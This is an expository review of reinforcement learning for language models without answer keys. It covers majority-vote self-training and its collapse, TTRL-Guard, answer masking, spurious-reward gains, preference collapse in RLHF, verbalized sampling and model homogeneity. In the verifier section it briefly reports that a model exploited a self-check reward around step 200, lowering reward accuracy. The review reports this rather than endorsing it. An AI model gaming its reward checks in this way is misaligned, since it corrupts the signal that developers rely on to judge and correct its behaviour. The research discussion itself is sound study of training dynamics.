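Across models and benchmarks, 21.6% of problems deteriorated and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Far fewer problems deteriorated for stronger models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems deteriorated for the Llama model, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

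The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy. The problems that deteriorated lost 0.63 in accuracy on average, which should lower the overall score by about 34 points, and the only group that improved contained under 1% of the problems. Yet pass@1 on the same benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The gap could be explained if the scores came from an earlier checkpoint than the problem counts. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size for this model is uncertain.

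To detect the window without an answer key, Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate peaks while the leading answers have similar numbers of votes and falls as the majority becomes stable, before accuracy visibly drops. In the Llama run, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the rate had fallen.

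A falling flip rate shows that the vote has settled, but not whether the answer is right. The rate would fall for both problems in the worked example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the vote's error into a wrong underlying majority and noise from the limited number of samples. They note that identifying the first generally requires outside supervision, so their method only makes updates more cautious where the vote looks noisy. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

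Lin and colleagues propose a fix called TTRL-Guard. While the majority answer keeps changing, it shrinks rewards and also gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It skips some updates on problems where answers once competed but one now dominates. In the worked example, the correct minority answer starts at 0.30 and qualifies for the small reward, but after one full round it has fallen to 0.18 and no longer does. The protection therefore has to act very early.

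TTRL-Guard cut the share of deteriorating problems for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%. (The 60.2% and the 53.8% given elsewhere come from separate breakdowns of the same run.) Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for this model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method helps most when the model's initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and its settings may need retuning for each dataset.

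### Why larger training sets can collapse

The theorem considers each problem separately, so it cannot explain why the number of problems matters. He, Zuo and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with each run lasting 600 steps of 32 problems. Training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. With the largest set, the model saw each problem only about once, so repeated training on the same wrong majority answer cannot have caused that collapse. Training on some problems must have damaged the model's answers to others. The model also drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

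Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the threshold with a simple model. Every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and its own adjustable parameter. All problems also share one parameter that moves every answer the same way, as a general preference for a format or a particular number might. If p is the probability of +, a vote among three samples pushes the problem toward + by an average of

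p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If one problem has p = 0.6 and another has p = 0.4, their pushes on the shared parameter are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If sampling noise then raises both probabilities by 0.05, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, so the shared parameter moves further toward + and the disturbance grows. When the model is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising both by 0.02 gives pushes of +0.062 and −0.080, which reverse the disturbance. Disturbances stop growing and start reversing when the preferred answer has a probability of about 0.79.

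The outcome depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter gets only its share of the updates, so with N problems it takes N times as long to become confident. The shared parameter collects updates from every problem, so the disturbance grows at the same speed for any N. A larger training set gives it more time to grow before the problems settle. Ding's estimate of the critical number of problems is

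N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)]),

where λ is the strength of the shared coupling and δ is the size of the initial disturbance. F(a) is the push at the initial confidence a, and F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096.

In simulations, raising λ eightfold lowered the critical size from 5,750 problems to 60, a slightly larger drop than the inverse-square rule predicts. The critical size rose with initial confidence, from 189 problems when the preferred answers started at a probability of 0.54 to 8,740 when they started at 0.75. Models that started above 0.79 never collapsed. A sixteenfold increase in batch size only roughly doubled the critical size.

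More data can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its own answers to others, additional problems make it settle on those answers faster. Ding's formula implies that, with initial probabilities of 0.62, no training set is large enough to cause collapse once the squared strength of this helpful coupling reaches about a fifth of the squared strength of the harmful one.

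Ding's predictions partly held in a small Transformer that compared two sums of digits. Removing the shared direction from its output prevented collapse in every run, and adding it back restored collapse. But forecasts based on the network before self-training matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network with no predicted risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that used both answers. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory explains the threshold that He, Zuo and colleagues found but does not yet predict it.

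### Hiding the answer from the update

A shared preference can form in the tokens of the final answer. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that during training on the majority vote, the model's probabilities for these tokens diverged from the original model's much faster than its probabilities for the reasoning did. Eventually the model gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems.

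Their method still computes rewards from the answers but does not update on the answer tokens, so training can increase the reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to an answer. Each reasoning path's reward is the share of samples that reach the same answer, plus a reward for correct format. To estimate this share better, the model also reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each pair, and the method counts these answers too.

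The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

| | Before training | Majority vote, best checkpoint | Masked answers, no paired comparisons | Full method | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

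As the majority-vote column shows, stopping at the best checkpoint kept 75% to 83% of the gain from training on correct answers. But Ye and colleagues chose that checkpoint with a labelled validation set, so this method still needs some answers. With masking, training stayed stable for ten passes over the data without early stopping. Training was also stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse.

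Masking doesn't correct a wrong majority, because reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still earns the higher reward. It also preserves only part of the model's diversity. In test-time training, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@8 on AMC problems fell from 63.9% to 55.4% with the majority vote and to 57.8% with masking. The Llama model's fell from 49.4% to 31.3% with the majority vote and to 41.0% with masking. Only Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved, from 56.6% to 57.8%.

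An outside verifier can correct a wrong majority, and its verdict doesn't shift as the model changes. It doesn't always need an answer key. For example, a program can test a proposed integral at several points. With such a tool, the method becomes ordinary RLVR, with the effects on diversity described in earlier cases. He, Zuo and colleagues tried a weaker substitute on Countdown, asking the model itself to check whether its expression reached the target. The model exploited this check around step 200, and the accuracy of the rewards dropped, but it recovered and stayed above 50%. The model's accuracy on the task ended higher than with an entropy reward. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, while a base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

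### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Some models improve even when the majority answer is almost always wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly every initial majority answer was incorrect. Training on them still raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, so correct labels cannot explain the gain.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a more extreme case, in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Random and wrong-answer rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

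Their explanation starts from GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its ceiling, which would be above 1. The limit therefore cuts off increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones, so random updates strengthen what the model already tends to do instead of canceling out. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons in Python code without running it. This habit is correlated with higher accuracy, and random rewards raised its frequency from 65% to over 90%.

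Later tests cast doubt on whether the limit is the main cause of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that updates hit the limit too rarely to explain them, and that the lower entropy the limit produces is not enough to improve accuracy. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) still reports large gains with the limit switched off, although its rewards for format and length carry more information than random ones. The habit of writing code is not essential either. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of reasoning task while almost never using code.

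Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds signs of MATH-500 in the model's training data and repeats the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems. On these, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that retrieve memorized answers. The gains also depend on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training in which Qwen2.5-Math improved with mathematical prompts. With ordinary chat prompts, it barely changed on MATH and got worse on AMC.

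Much of the gain that test-time reinforcement learning produced in Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have little to do with whether the majority vote was right. Training on the vote raised the model's MATH-500 score by 36.7 points, but training on random rewards raised it by more than half that amount. The 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is better evidence that the vote itself helps, because random rewards have mostly failed to improve Llama models.

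## Preference training and the amplification of biased answers

Unlike self-training, which rewards the model's own majority answer, preference training relies on people, or a model that imitates their judgments, to decide which answers to reward. Developers use preference training for tasks that no verifier can grade, such as writing a joke or giving career advice. The most probable answer to such a request may be slanted or stale without being false, so checking it against an answer key would not reveal the problem.

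The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score r for each response that reproduces their choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, with a KL penalty of strength β. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Both methods have the optimum from the first section, p(y) exp(r(y)/β), renormalized. Scores learned from preferences are graded, unlike a verifier's binary output, and the optimum magnifies every difference between them.

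### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the answers' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is 58. The table shows the resulting percentage share of A for three base models.

| | Base gives A 20% | Base gives A 50% | Base gives A 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
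| β = 1 | 27.3 | 60.0 | 85.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 36.0 | 69.2 | 90.0 |
| β = 0.1 | 93.5 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

Only one cell reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, where a minority preference almost disappears, "preference collapse". They emphasize that skew inherited from the base model distorts the result even at β = 1 with a perfect reward model. The middle column follows from the same formula with no skew in the base model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this point directly, stating that the optimum raises the population's preferences to the power 1/β, which in practice can be the 10th or 100th power.

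Collapse keeps average user satisfaction, which RLHF optimizes, close to its maximum. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, as the raters do, a model that answers A 98% of the time gives a random user the answer they prefer about 60% of the time. A model that matches the 60/40 split does so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Matching therefore needs a justification other than average satisfaction, such as fair representation of a minority view.

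### Restoring the original proportions

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one, so that training maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y) − Σ q(y) ln q(y).

Without the base model, the algebra from the first section gives an optimum proportional to e^r(y). For the two answers above, that is 1.5 to 1, or 60/40. They also show that no essentially different regularizer works. Requiring this optimum for every set of scores gives a differential equation whose solutions are −ln q plus terms that do not affect the optimum.

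They want this property only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 40% of raters share a factual error, a model that matches the raters will repeat the error 40% of the time.

Dropping the base model causes the same problem as reward-proportional targets, because meaningless texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Their practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the base model, and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest.

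To test it, they generated pairs of responses and measured the average KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for each pair and the reward model's preference. At β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. They report a larger improvement of 41% for OPT at β = 0.1, but in that test they also divide the reward by β, so a 60/40 preference becomes a 98/2 target.

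Even a divergence of 1.57 is a poor match, since a model that gave both responses equal probability would have a divergence of only 0.51 from a 90/10 preference. This is partly due to the measure, because two long responses usually differ enormously in probability even if they express the same opinion. Whether a view has collapsed depends on the total probability of all the responses that express it. The regularizer is also defined over texts rather than views, so it favours answers with many acceptable wordings, as other such targets do.

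The new method also produced less varied text by the paper's entropy measure, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, while average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which tests entropy bonuses on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, notes that a model can raise the total entropy of its responses just by writing longer ones. In pilot runs for *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), a standard entropy term was unstable and the model degraded after about 70 steps, so the researchers switched to rewarding diversity directly.

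*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* keeps the base model but splits the KL penalty into an entropy term with weight a and a term for the base model's log-probability with weight b. The optimum is then proportional to p(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a). Setting a to 1 preserves the raters' odds, and b separately controls how much the base model's probabilities affect the result.

### A preference for familiar text

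Preference data could narrow a model even where raters have no majority view on substance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that feels familiar, as psychological research on fluency and repeated exposure would suggest. They use the base model's log-probability as a gauge of familiarity and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + w ln p(y),

where u is the response's real usefulness and w is the weight of familiarity. Inserting this into the RLHF optimum gives

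p(y) exp([u(y) + w ln p(y)] / β) = p(y)^(1 + w/β) exp(u(y)/β).

Among equally useful responses, the target of preference training is the power distribution with exponent 1 + w/β. This distribution is a side effect of the raters' preferences, whereas in the earlier cases it came from deliberate sampling or training.

To estimate w, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more probable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, with w = 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. At β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 or 7.5, respectively.

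Those exponents are far too large for long responses, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token while the derivation uses the total. If all responses have T tokens, the exponent on a response's total probability is 1 + w/(βT). At w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this is about 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability, the measured bias multiplies the odds of the more probable one by 1.8, whereas an exponent of 6.7 on the total would multiply them by more than 10⁴⁹. The corrected effect still sharpens the distribution, but modestly, and it is strongest for short answers.

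Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of w may reflect good judgment by the raters.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same joke each time. Verbalized sampling instead asks the model for five jokes with their probabilities. They reason that a narrowed model still returns its most typical output, but that the most typical output for this request is a varied list.

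The tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt, on 2025 models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automatic score is 100% minus the average similarity between the responses' numerical representations. Human raters scored pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
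|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for about 90% of the gain on both measures. For poems and stories, the request for probabilities accounts for more of the gain, as measured by human ratings. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

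The added variety also improved training data. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% on three mathematics benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 problems that GPT-4.1 wrote one at a time lowered the score to 26.1%. Problems written in lists raised it to 30.5%, and problems written in lists with probabilities raised it to 32.7%.

A later test is less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measures how much of the range of valid answers a model covers on simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request to generate all answers covered 92.8%, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the difference comes from the format of the prompt. When the prompts with and without probabilities both used the system-prompt format, adding probabilities raised coverage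 from 76.3% to 77.6% for GPT-4o and from 83.0% to 89.3% for Llama. Most of the method's benefit may come from explicitly asking for many different answers.

### When the average problem favours the easy method

Preference collapse comes from averaging over people who disagree, and averaging over problems that need different methods can do similar damage, even when a verifier grades each answer accurately. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with decimal comparisons. A model can tell that 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by reading the digits from left to right, but it has to calculate to decide whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0.

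Bu and colleagues model each reasoning step as a move between statements in a Markov chain, where the next statement depends only on the current one. An easy path uses only high-probability moves, and a hard path includes at least one rare move. Each type of question covers many problems, and a given path solves only some of them. They prove that several common algorithms, including GRPO without a KL penalty, drive the probability of every hard path toward zero. The language model then fails on problems that only a hard path can solve.

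Suppose the easy path solves 80% of the problems, the hard path solves the other 20%, and the model cannot tell which path a problem needs. If it takes the easy path 80% of the time, its accuracy on one attempt is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and 16 attempts solve 99% of the problems. If it always takes the easy path, its accuracy on one attempt rises to 80%, but 16 attempts still solve only 80%. The curves cross as they did in the mathematics case, even though this example has no verifier error or noise from small batches.

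The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the chain's initial state records only the type of question, so the model has to choose a path without seeing the particular numbers. A language model does see the numbers and could learn to calculate only when the problem requires it. The second is that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability in the base model. Calculation breaks this assumption in the paper's example, since it works on both comparisons. A rare method that works more often than the common one would earn a higher average reward, and training should eventually favour it if the model samples it.

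The evidence comes from a simulation of a chain with four layers of two states each, not from a language model. The table gives the percentage of generated paths of each kind. The last column is for a second task that the training did not target.

| | Easy, valid | Hard, valid | Invalid | Valid on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| REINFORCE, a basic algorithm | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
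| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Rejecting paths that are already likely | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 55.9 |

Both remedies, in the last two rows, keep hard paths at about a quarter of the valid ones, close to their original share, but they leave a third or more of all paths invalid. The algorithms that collapse leave under 3% invalid.

Bu and colleagues extend the argument to reward models that choose among samples. A reward model trained to predict average correctness will score the common method above the rare one, even on a problem where only the rare one works. In their simulation, choosing each step by this score produced easy paths 99% of the time. Choosing among complete paths produced 21% easy paths and 7% hard ones, almost the same as before selection, so this part of the simulation does not show the predicted bias.

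### Social and political slant

The derivations above apply equally to opinions and stereotypes, and some measurements fit them. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which models trained by RLHF with a reverse KL penalty expressed a limited range of political views. But measuring a finished model cannot separate the effect of sharpening from a skew in the base model, the raters or the training text.

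Repeated self-training could amplify a bias. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as an automated loop in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a model chooses the man in 60% of decisions between an equally qualified man and woman. Suppose also that it judges its own outputs, and that its preference for familiar text raises its current distribution to the power 1.2 each round. The man's share would reach 73% after five rounds and 92% after ten. These figures are calculations from the typicality formula. An outside judge or a filter for stereotypes could stop the drift in any round.

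To test the prediction, researchers would need to train one base model on the same comparisons at several sharpening strengths and record the share of each opinion or stereotype each time. Xiao and colleagues varied β, but they measured agreement with a reward model on general chat prompts. Other studies compare finished models, or the same model in two settings, which can reveal a slant but not how it depends on sharpening.

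Apsel and Jones (2026) make a comparison of the second kind in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave models lists of words and asked them to assign one of two names or groups to each word, such as "Ben" or "Julia" to words about careers and families. Scores range from −1, when every choice reverses the stereotype, to 1, when every choice follows it. The test covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each.

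| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest, because the same model ran with reasoning on and off. The first row compares two different models, and Llama reasoned only because it was prompted to. Reasoning had no significant effect on non-social associations, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers emphasized during training, which would explain why only social associations weakened.

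If so, the effect of sharpening a model's output distribution depends on which response training has made most probable. A model whose most probable response is even-handed could become less stereotyped as its distribution sharpens. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is even-handed, though, because a model that attaches "Ben" to every word also scores zero. Apsel and Jones also cite earlier studies in which reasoning increased bias on more explicit tests.

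### Do different models converge on the same answers?

Sharpening can make two models agree more often if they favor the same answer, and less often if they favor different ones. Suppose two models choose between answers A and B. If each picks A 60% of the time, they agree in 52% of cases, and after sharpening raises both to about 98%, they agree in about 97%. If one starts at 60% and the other at 40%, the same sharpening lowers their agreement from 48% to about 3%, so a small difference in initial preference can become a consistent difference in answers.

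In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures of similarity and at least 30 responses per model for each prompt. Responses from different models were nearly as close in overall meaning as responses from the same model. The average distance was 0.176 between different models, 0.101 within the same model and 0.895 for random pairs. Responses differed much more in wording, length, and opening and closing phrases.

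They also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. The distance between responses from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, so models were repeating themselves more. The distance between responses from different models rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Distance in overall meaning fell by 10%, but a finer comparison of individual sentences showed a rise of 9.6%. The sentence comparison matched human raters' judgments of meaning better, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42. Earlier reports that models are converging relied mostly on the coarser measure.

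The trend over releases cannot be attributed to sharpening, because the models also changed in size, architecture and training data. Comparing checkpoints within a training pipeline narrows the possible explanations. The distance in overall meaning between two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine tenths of the convergence came with preference training. Sentence content and wording also converged. However, both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar preference data could have made them more alike regardless of how strong the sharpening was.
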